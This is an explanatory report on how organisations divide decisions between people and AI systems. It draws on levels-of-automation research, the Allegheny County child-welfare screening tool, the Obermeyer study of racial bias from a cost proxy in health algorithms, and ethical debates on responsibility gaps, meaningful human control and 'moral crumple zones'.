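# Designing the human role in AI decisions: when to replace, when to assist, and when to let outputs act automatically

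## What it means for an AI system to replace or assist a decision

Banks, hospitals, courts and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in making decisions about people, such as whether a payment goes through, which scan a doctor reads first, or who gets a benefit. An AI system replaces a human decision when its result settles the case and takes effect without a person judging the case first. It assists a decision when a person judges the case with the system's result as one input and can decide otherwise.

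The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than current AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better, which is reprinted in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Fitts listed perceiving patterns and exercising judgement as human strengths, and speed, force and deduction as machine strengths. Sheridan notes that the list is now outdated. Human factors, the engineering field that studies people at work with machines, later produced most of the vocabulary that designers of AI systems now use.

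### Output, decision and action

Suppose someone buys a laptop online at two in the morning. The bank's software compares the purchase with the customer's past spending and gives it a fraud score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is the output, and it has not yet affected the payment. The decision is the choice to stop the payment or let it through. A fraud analyst can make that choice after looking at the account, or the bank can apply a rule that every payment scoring above 0.9 should be stopped. The action is carrying out the decision, in this case by stopping the payment.

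People usually describe this as "the AI blocked my card", which leaves out the bank's choices about how to use the score. The bank could raise the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, and the same score would let the laptop purchase through. It could also keep the threshold and change the action, for example by holding the payment for ten minutes while the customer answers a text message. Some human judgement remains, because a person chose the 0.9 threshold. But that person judged a whole class of payments in advance and never looked at this one, so this counts as replacement.

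One output can also feed several processes. While an analyst is still reviewing the laptop payment, the same score of 0.93 may already have lowered the customer's credit limit. This is an automatic connection, a link through which an output starts another process without a person acting in between. The bank uses the same score to assist a human decision about the payment and to automate the decision about the credit limit.

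### Four stages and ten levels

A designer can automate some parts of a decision and leave the rest to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Automation at each stage can range from none to complete, and a single system may automate some stages more than others.

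The 2000 model built on an earlier scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels. In paraphrase, from the original wording that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reprint in *Human control of AI systems* (2024), they run as follows:

1. The person does everything up to the carrying out, which the computer does on command.
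2. The computer helps to work out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out once the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person enough warning to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and reports afterwards.
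8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if someone asks.
9. The computer does the whole job, and its program determines what the person hears about it.
10. The program also determines whether to do the job in the first place.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in choosing between replacing and assisting. If the person is away from the desk, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. When a bank moves from "stop the payment when the analyst agrees" to "stop the payment unless the analyst objects within a minute", the system goes from assisting the analyst to replacing them for every payment they do not reach on a busy night, even though the bank may see the move as a small change to a screen.

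Three familiar systems show how the two scales work together.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out | Level (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Automatic: position, map, traffic | Automatic: travel time for each route | Suggests a route; the driver picks | The driver | 3 |
| Email spam filter | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic: moves the message to a junk folder | 8 |
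| Phone camera | Automatic: light, distance, movement | Automatic | Focus and exposure automatic; the user picks the picture and the moment | Automatic, once the user presses the button | 7 for focus, 1 for taking the picture |

Satellite navigation is almost fully automatic at the first two stages and not automatic at all at the last. With a standing order at a bank, by contrast, the customer does all the thinking and a computer pays the rent every month. No single level of automation describes the camera, because it handles more than one decision. Anyone who assigns a level to a system has to say which decision it applies to.

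Automation at an early stage can also narrow a choice that formally stays with a person. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, applied the four stages to judges' work and described low, intermediate, high and full automation of each. When automation of the choosing stage is high, the computer ranks the possible decisions and shows the judge a reduced set to choose from, without giving reasons. When the gathering stage is fully automated, the computer filters and prioritises the material and displays none of it.

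Barysė and Sarel then asked 296 people in Lithuania, in an online survey, how much automation at each stage would give the fairest result. Respondents favoured an intermediate amount for gathering information and less for the later stages. Those with a legal profession wanted less automation than the others for carrying out the decision. Lithuanian judges did not use AI directly at the time, so the answers reflect expectations rather than experience. They suggest that surveys should ask the public about each stage separately instead of asking whether courts should use AI, since the same people give different answers for different stages.

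### Two objections to the scales

On both scales, more automation seems to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for high levels of both.

Shneiderman's best example is pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A machine that picks doses from body sensors has more automation, but the patient has no say, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation. It needs a lock that typically blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred design combines the trigger with sensors and machine learning that set a suitable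 dose. It also explains the limits to the patient and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps for failures.

Shneiderman thinks some systems should limit human control. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and aircraft have locks that keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. He also warns against trusting automation too much, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the pilots' manual.

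This defeats the one-dimensional scale less than it first appears to. In the preferred pump, the patient decides when to ask for relief and the machine decides how much to give, so there are two decisions, each with its own level, as with the camera. For any single decision at a single moment, either a person or a machine still makes the final choice. But Shneiderman is right that much of what people mean by control lies outside that moment, in seeing what the machine is doing, changing its settings and undoing mistakes. The 1978 scale leaves most of that out. In Shneiderman's examples, the person using the control also feels the result, as the patient does with the pump, but this is usually not true of decisions about people. When a customer is locked out of an account because of a fraud score, high human control may mean that the bank's staff have a lot of control while the customer has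 none.

The other objection is empirical. Engineers had hoped to use levels to predict how well people would perform with a given design. David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on such scales for decades, reviewed the problems with them in 2018. *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, from EE World Online, lists some of the complaints he noted, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wanted to keep and refine the levels, partly because designers had nothing better.

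Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that 65 years of imprecise prediction were enough. The main evidence for the levels was a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 experiments. Only four of the 18 had used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff tasks outside their expertise. For these four, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance in normal operation, where 1 means that more automation always went with better performance and −1 that it always went with worse. The correlations were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which are too inconsistent to guide the design of a control room.

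They also reported that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on the idea of levels asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and no one did.

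Jamieson and Skraaning followed this with an experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), in which licensed crews ran procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The meta-analysis had found that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people less aware of what is going on and less able to cope when it fails. Supporters of this finding call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The simulator crews became more aware with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

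Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including some who worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that a valve in the simulated plant had failed while the automated assistant kept working. A working assistant ought to help people deal with a broken valve, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when the assistant itself fails. They added that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were, that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These objections, especially the one about the valve, are a good defense of the theory against this refutation. But they don't supply the missing evidence from real workplaces, and Wickens and colleagues themselves consider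 the question open.

The scales remain useful for describing a system. Going through the four stages and asking who or what does each one will often reveal a filter or an automatic letter that nobody had thought of as part of the decision. Sheridan writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that they were never intended as design guidance in the 1978 report. A designer choosing an arrangement needs other criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues consider first the effects on the people doing the work, then the reliability of the automation and how serious the consequences of its decisions would be.

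### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers also describe the human role by its place in a control loop, the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, acts, and senses the result. A human is in the loop when a person must act on each case before the output takes effect, as at level 5 and below. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as at level 6. A human is out of the loop when nobody can step in, and people find out afterwards or not at all. Level 7 can be on or out of the loop, depending on whether the report arrives in time for someone to step in. For example, a report that arrives after a payment has bounced is too late to stop the bounce, but it may be in time to stop the account freeze that would follow.

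These terms describe a formal arrangement. In human factors, "out of the loop" has an older sense that describes a person who has lost track of what the system is doing and so notices trouble late or cannot deal with it. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* applies the term even to people whose task is to accept or reject a computer's actions. By that standard, an analyst who clicks "agree" on 400 fraud alerts a day may be out of the loop, even though the job description puts them in it. This is why it matters in law whether a person's involvement was meaningful, and why psychologists study automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine.

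A person on the loop, who supervises the system and intervenes only when needed, has an even harder job. Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who rarely intervene lose skill and attention, perform worse when they have to intervene, and so give their organisation a reason to automate more. They cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447, where operators could neither work out what had failed nor fix it.

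In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to people who label training data or rate a model's answers so that developers can train it further. They influence how the system behaves in general, but they do not see the case of the customer with the laptop and cannot change its outcome. This second meaning causes confusion in contracts and policy documents, because a supplier who promises a human in the loop in this sense has promised nothing about individual decisions. In this report, the phrase always means a person who acts on the case.

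### Three choices for the designer

Anyone who puts an AI system into a working process has to decide whether its output will replace a human decision or assist one, and whether that output will be allowed to trigger other processes without a person in between. They also have to decide whether the system will help the people whose decisions it changes do their jobs. A system with accurate outputs can still fail to do this, for example if it leaves a caseworker to defend refusals they cannot explain.

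Design starts with describing the decision and the jobs around it, because a designer who does not know what a caseworker is meant to achieve cannot tell whether a system helps. Ethical and legal limits come next, since they can rule out an arrangement however well it performs. Within those limits, tests can show whether the person, the system or the two together decide best, and which cases are safe to automate. If people keep the decision, they need the time, information and authority to disagree with the output. Connecting outputs automatically to other processes comes after that, because any remaining errors will carry over into those processes. AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves using tools that change things outside them, come last. An agent's output may be a command that runs at once, which leaves a person almost no time to intervene between output,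 decision and action.

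## Describing the decision and the people whose work it changes

Describing a decision before changing it means finding out who makes it now, what information they have, how much discretion they have (freedom to choose among outcomes the rules allow), who acts on the result, whom it affects, and who is accountable for it.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the child-welfare office must decide whether to investigate a family when someone reports that a child may be in danger. Researchers have studied this decision before and after the county introduced a predictive tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the office made the decision before then. State law required an investigation of every report of abuse. For other reports, which mainly concerned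 neglect, a call screener recommended whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviewed the recommendation. Screeners had the caller's account and could look up the children and adults involved in a county database of arrests, foster care placements and other records. The county expected them to check the database, but it gave little guidance on how to use what they found and could not tell whether they had looked. A different worker carried out any investigation, and only a court could order a child's removal.

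Screeners never learned what happened to the families afterwards. A diagram of the process would probably leave this out, since diagrams show the steps people take and not the information they don't receive. But people who get no feedback have little chance to improve, and a risk score doesn't provide that feedback. The county might have gained something just by telling screeners how their cases turned out.

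Written procedures also describe only part of the work. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy in practice, because they have too many cases and too little time to follow every rule and so develop their own routines. Workplace researchers similarly distinguish work as prescribed, which the procedure sets out, from work as done. Suppose a benefits officer always phones a claimant before sending a demand for money. No rule requires the call, but it catches many mistakes. A designer who automates the written procedure will remove the call without knowing it existed.

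Asking people to describe their jobs may not reveal such habits, because people forget to mention what they do every day. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers sat in on meetings where caseworkers used algorithms before interviewing 20 people, including caseworkers, supervisors, data specialists and therapists. This let them ask about moments they had seen, such as someone's frustration with the misuse of a tool.

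The description also has to include people who never use the system. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, suggest finding them by mapping the whole process. In their example, an AI system designs attachments for surgical robots, and the map shows eight groups, including the radiologists whose scans the system uses and the technicians who print the finished part. For each risk, Douglas and colleagues then ask who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed. The person exposed often has no say in the decision, as with the bank customer locked out over a fraud score.

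### Function and task

A role's function is what the person in it is there to achieve and is accountable for, while its tasks are the separate pieces of work that person does. A hiring manager's tasks include reading application forms and arranging interviews. The manager's function is to choose someone who can do the job and to treat applicants fairly, which includes judging unusual cases, giving reasons and correcting mistakes.

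Suppose 300 people apply for a nursing post and an AI system shows the manager the 20 it ranks highest. The system has taken over most of the reading, which the manager may welcome. But one of the other 280 applicants is an experienced nurse who spent the last eight years looking after a parent, and the manager will never see her application.

A system supports someone's function if, after the change, that person can still notice, weigh, explain, correct and answer for what the role requires. For the hiring manager, noticing means seeing the nurse's application at all, and weighing means setting her experience against the gap in her career. Explaining the decision means giving her a true reason that she can understand, and a rank of 143rd barely explains anything. Correcting a mistake means reopening her application while the post is still vacant. To answer for the decision, the manager must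 be able to defend it to her, to a director or to a tribunal without blaming the software.

If the answer to any part of the test is no, the employer can change the design, for example by also showing the manager every application with a long career gap, or can give that part of the function to someone else. The standard should be what the role requires, not what people managed before. Otherwise Allegheny's screeners would pass the test despite hearing nothing about the families, simply because they never had heard anything. The test covers only what people are able to do, so the employer should separately measure how well they do it. A manager who rarely reads applications may get worse at judging them.

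### Predicting cost when the question is need

A system can take over tasks and make accurate predictions but still fail to serve the function's purpose because it predicts the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need it most.

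*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

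The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, and the cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. This was because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust their doctors.

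*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, since cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it reliably. The flaw appears only when someone asks whether cost is an acceptable stand-in for need among people with unequal access to care.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match this result, because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital could only know about afterwards. A second experiment better shows what a designer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models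 on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
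| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. All three models did reasonably well on all the outcomes, so a buyer who compared them only on accuracy might have seen little reason to prefer one.

The doctors' review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not responsible for all of the shortfall. Still, adding a human decision after the prediction was far less effective than changing what the software predicted.

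The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programme existed partly to save money. A designer can expose this kind of conflict by writing down what the system infers separately from what action the inference supports. *AI Mismatches* (2025) does this for two tools in Allegheny County. One estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, to help a worker decide how much attention a report needs. The other, Hello Baby, helps the county offer early support to families. A wrong high score could lead to an investigation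 in the first case and an offer of help in the second, so an error rate that is tolerable for Hello Baby may be too high for screening reports.

### How Allegheny's screeners used the score

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and combined two predictions. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain that one model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave every child in a report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score. When the foster care score reached 18, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor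 could still approve closing it.

According to Allegheny County Analytics (2024), the county also withholds the score from the investigator and any later caseworker, so a high score cannot influence their view of the family. The tool supports only the intake decision, which staff make more than 80 times a day.

One model predicts entry into foster care, which officials and a court decide, and the other predicts a new report, which depends on a neighbour or teacher deciding to call. Neither predicts whether a child is in danger now. Screeners also have to consider what the caller said and whether the county has investigated the family recently. Cheng and colleagues interviewed screeners and found they were aiming at different outcomes from those the tool predicted.

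The tool's data are also disputed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the criticism that appearing in public programme records is largely a sign of poverty, so the tool may bring poor families more scrutiny instead of more help. The tool's creators have replied that using the data may be justifiable because it makes predictions more accurate. The tool has reportedly faced legal scrutiny over its use of disability information. Its second version no longer used public assistance as an input.

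For some time after the launch, a software fault made the tool misread some of its inputs, often as zeros, and show some screeners the wrong score. This created an experiment that researchers could not have run on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen.

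Screeners paid attention to the tool. The county still investigated about 45% of reports, but it chose more of those with high scores. Of the reports that qualified for the "mandatory" label under the tool's rules, staff investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

Staff also caught some of the errors. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the tool had understated the risk. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

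An error here means that the score differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs, not necessarily that it was wrong about the child. But the investigations gave some independent support for the screeners' choices. Among the investigated reports in that 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others. The result for false alarms is weaker, since a family with a mistaken mandatory label still had a better than even chance of being investigated.

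De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why screeners did this well, but they suggest it helped that staff could still open the original records, which had the correct information. The staff had also learned the job without a score, and people who start after the tool arrives may not do as well. A designer who replaces the records with a summary of the model's inputs would save time but remove a way for staff to notice wrong scores, because the summary would contain the same zeros.

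In later research on race, Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent them better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the corrected results. The last row of the table shows what a stricter rule would have done, calculated from that paper's counts.

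| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" reports only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Part of the 17.9-point gap comes from a rule that would have led to investigations of far more children than the staff investigated. Even under the stricter rule, the gap would have been wider than it was when staff made the decisions with the tool.

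The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is better. They add that the comparison measures staff against the tool's targets, which the staff were not trying to hit.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only rule is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions on reports from 2010 to 2020, before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and that it cut the gap in removals from home within three months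 by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the tool set investigation as the default. Two of the three authors helped write the report on the tool's development, which is a reason to want a replication. Still, their longer period and their checks on earlier trends make this the best evidence on whether the county did better with the tool than without it. The tool-only rule remains relevant to anyone thinking of removing the screeners.

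Neither comparison shows directly whether children are safer. A field experiment by Grimon and Mills in a different county gives more direct evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that randomly giving workers access to a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The results suggested that having the score let workers concentrate on other parts of the report. *Better Together* (2025) explains that these workers could also open a prevention case, connect the family with other services, inform the police, or choose between a more and a less intrusive investigation. Describing such a decision as "investigate or not" leaves out much of the worker's discretion.

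### What overseers ask for, and what affected people need

Allegheny's screeners kept their old job, with a score to consider, but in many other workplaces the AI system does the old job and the expert checks the results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops that studied this change with 12 people who had marked student tests in computer science or psychology. An AI system had already marked 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check them, or about 15 seconds per answer.

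Most of the participants began by marking everything again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One participant said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits.

The participants said it would help to understand their role and responsibilities, and to know the AI's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning. They also wanted a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. When they then designed screens on paper, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it would lead them to go through every test. Several wanted to sort the answers so that they could start with borderline cases or those where the AI was least confident.

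The workshops cannot show which screen catches the most errors, because they involved only twelve people with 20 minutes and printed tests. Some of what participants wanted may make checking worse, and Faas and colleagues warn that a friendly, human-like AI could increase bias. But the workshops do show that giving experts a checking task does not by itself give them a checking role. One participant took on the function of stopping students from failing because of an AI mistake, and had a better experience than the others, who were just getting through the tests.

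Students appear in this research mainly as a source of meaning for the people checking the marks. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that researchers studying human oversight generally share this weakness, because they ask whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement and tend to forget the person being judged. Ji thinks the central question is whether that person can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

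Some research, such as work on recourse, starts from the affected person and looks for changes that a rejected applicant could make to get a different result. Ji objects that this starts too late, after an institution has already decided what counts as a good result. The objection is stronger for life choices such as a career, Ji's main subject, than for benefit payments, where the claimant and the agency usually agree on what is at stake. But even with benefits, a caseworker can have excellent information and plenty of time while the claimant does not know that a computer flagged the case. In both kinds of decision, the test for supporting a function should therefore cover affected people, because they have a part in getting the decision right.

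### A worked description: the benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month and wants an AI system to flag suspected overpayments, where a claimant has received more money than the rules allow. Four officers check claims and have a combined 480 hours a month to do it, which is less than three minutes per claim. If a proper check takes half an hour, they can check 960 claims a month, fewer than one in ten.

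The officers must therefore already be choosing which claims to check, and the description has to start with that choice. They currently rely on tip-offs, sudden changes in reported earnings and experience. After picking a claim, an officer reads the file, often phones the claimant, and then decides whether there was an overpayment, how large it was, who caused it and whether to ask for the money back. The finance office carries out the decision, and appeals staff review it if the claimant objects. The head of the benefits service is accountable for the whole process.

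| Person | Part in the decision now | Function | What they need once the AI flags claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Chooses claims to check, reads the file, decides on the debt | Get the amount and the cause right, and tell an honest mistake from concealment | The records behind each flag, time to phone the claimant, authority to dismiss a flag, and news of how appeals end |
| Claimant | Reports changes in income or household, receives the letter, bears the loss | Give correct information and challenge a wrong decision | To know that a flag prompted the check and which facts it rests on, with a chance to correct them before losing money |
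| Appeals staff | Review disputed decisions and never use the AI system | Judge afresh whether the decision was right | The officer's own reasons, and the data as they stood on the day of the decision |
| Finance office | Changes payments and collects debts | Pay and recover the right sums, and refund mistakes | A clear mark that separates a suspicion from a decision, and a way to reverse a recovery |

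The agency still has to decide what the system will predict. The easiest data to use are past cases in which officers found an overpayment. A model trained on them would learn to recognize claims like those officers had checked and found to be overpaid, but it would have little data on the kinds of claim they seldom checked.

Even when a flag correctly identifies an overpayment, the officer must still decide whether the person should repay it. Suppose a care worker with irregular shifts reports her hours on time every month, but a clerk at the agency enters the wrong figure for March and she is paid too much. The flag is correct, but she may not have to repay the money because the agency made the mistake. If managers judge the system by how much money its flags recover, an officer who finds the clerk's error and cancels the debt will count as a failure, even though finding such errors is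 part of the officer's job.

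## Ethical arguments for and against handing over a decision

Suppose the benefits agency's system became good enough to decide, without an officer, which claimants must repay money. Even if tests showed that it made fewer mistakes than the officers, they would not settle whether the agency should use it. Some people would still object to having no officer involved. Others would say that the agency owes claimants the more accurate procedure, whether or not a person carries it out.

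*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important AI decisions. The proposals would either let people contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, let them opt out and have a person decide instead, or bar machines from making some kinds of decision altogether. An argument for human review on request may not support a ban, so it matters which of these proposals each argument supports.

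When a person gets involved also matters. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people choose every system's training data and target, so every machine decision has some human element. A right to a human decision therefore means something only if a person exercises judgement after the system has classified the individual.

### Who answers for the result

When an officer wrongly demands money from a claimant, the claimant knows whom to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes the harm, there is nobody to blame. We traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but neither can predict how a learning machine will behave, and it would be wrong to blame them for what they could not foresee. On his account, society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or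 accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

The argument works best for systems that keep learning while in use. If the agency trains a model once and leaves it unchanged, it cannot predict which claimants the model will get wrong, but it can measure how often the model errs and on what kinds of claim. An agency that knows one flag in five is mistaken and still sends out demands automatically has chosen to make those mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the result but still has to answer for it, because they chose to decide that way.

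The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control but did not agree on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what kind of control makes it fair to hold someone responsible. Having a person in the loop is not enough, since their only task might be to press a button when a light comes on. They propose that a system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

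Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would still respond correctly if these were different. One image-recognition program seemed to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies without error, but it was relying on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits model that used irregular working hours to find overpayments could go wrong in the same way. It might do well on past cases, but it would flag the care worker whenever her shifts changed, whether or not she had been overpaid.

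Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. We can trace responsibility to an earlier decision, as when we blame a drunk driver for deciding to drink. Tracing fails if a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave the moral decisions to the commander, who accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. The benefits agency's supplier might know that the model does badly on self-employed people but consider its use the agency's business. The head of the benefits service might accept full responsibility without knowing about the weakness.

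Neither condition requires a person to judge each case. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system can meet the duty to keep control by checking before the flight whether the system will allow the right response, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. The argument from responsibility therefore applies to every decision with serious consequences, but it allows a system to replace the human decision-maker if someone properly understands the system and answers for it. An officer who approves flags without understanding them does not meet this requirement.

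The conditions also do not specify whose reasons the system should track. If the agency's managers care only about recovering money, a system that pursues blameless claimants may track the managers' reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. In their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control and is guilty. Meaningful control ensures that someone is answerable for a decision, but the decision can still be a bad one.

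### A person kept in place to take the blame

Organisations often respond to worries about responsibility by putting a named person at the end of the process. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains Elish's idea that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology. This can happen by accident or by design. On the blog Memex, the journalist John Naughton gives the operators at Three Mile Island, the Air France pilots and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car as examples.

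A similar risk arises in decisions about people. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for disputed unemployment claims. An AI system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and a human referee would review the recommendation. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the document. One who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Such investigations could improve the tool, but they also make it easier to agree. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, so referees would largely depend on the AI system's account of the hearing when signing a ruling in their own names.

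An organisation may mention a human in the loop to make its system seem safe, without evidence that the person affects the decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice to greenwashing. It cites Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example in bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system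 greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. The correct action was always available except on the last flight, when the researchers made every action lead to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure before rating who was responsible.

Participants with one available action chose faster and were correct more often than those in the other groups, but they also felt less responsible. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. Restricting the actions therefore improved performance only when it left participants no real choice, and it then also reduced the sense of responsibility that human oversight is supposed to preserve.

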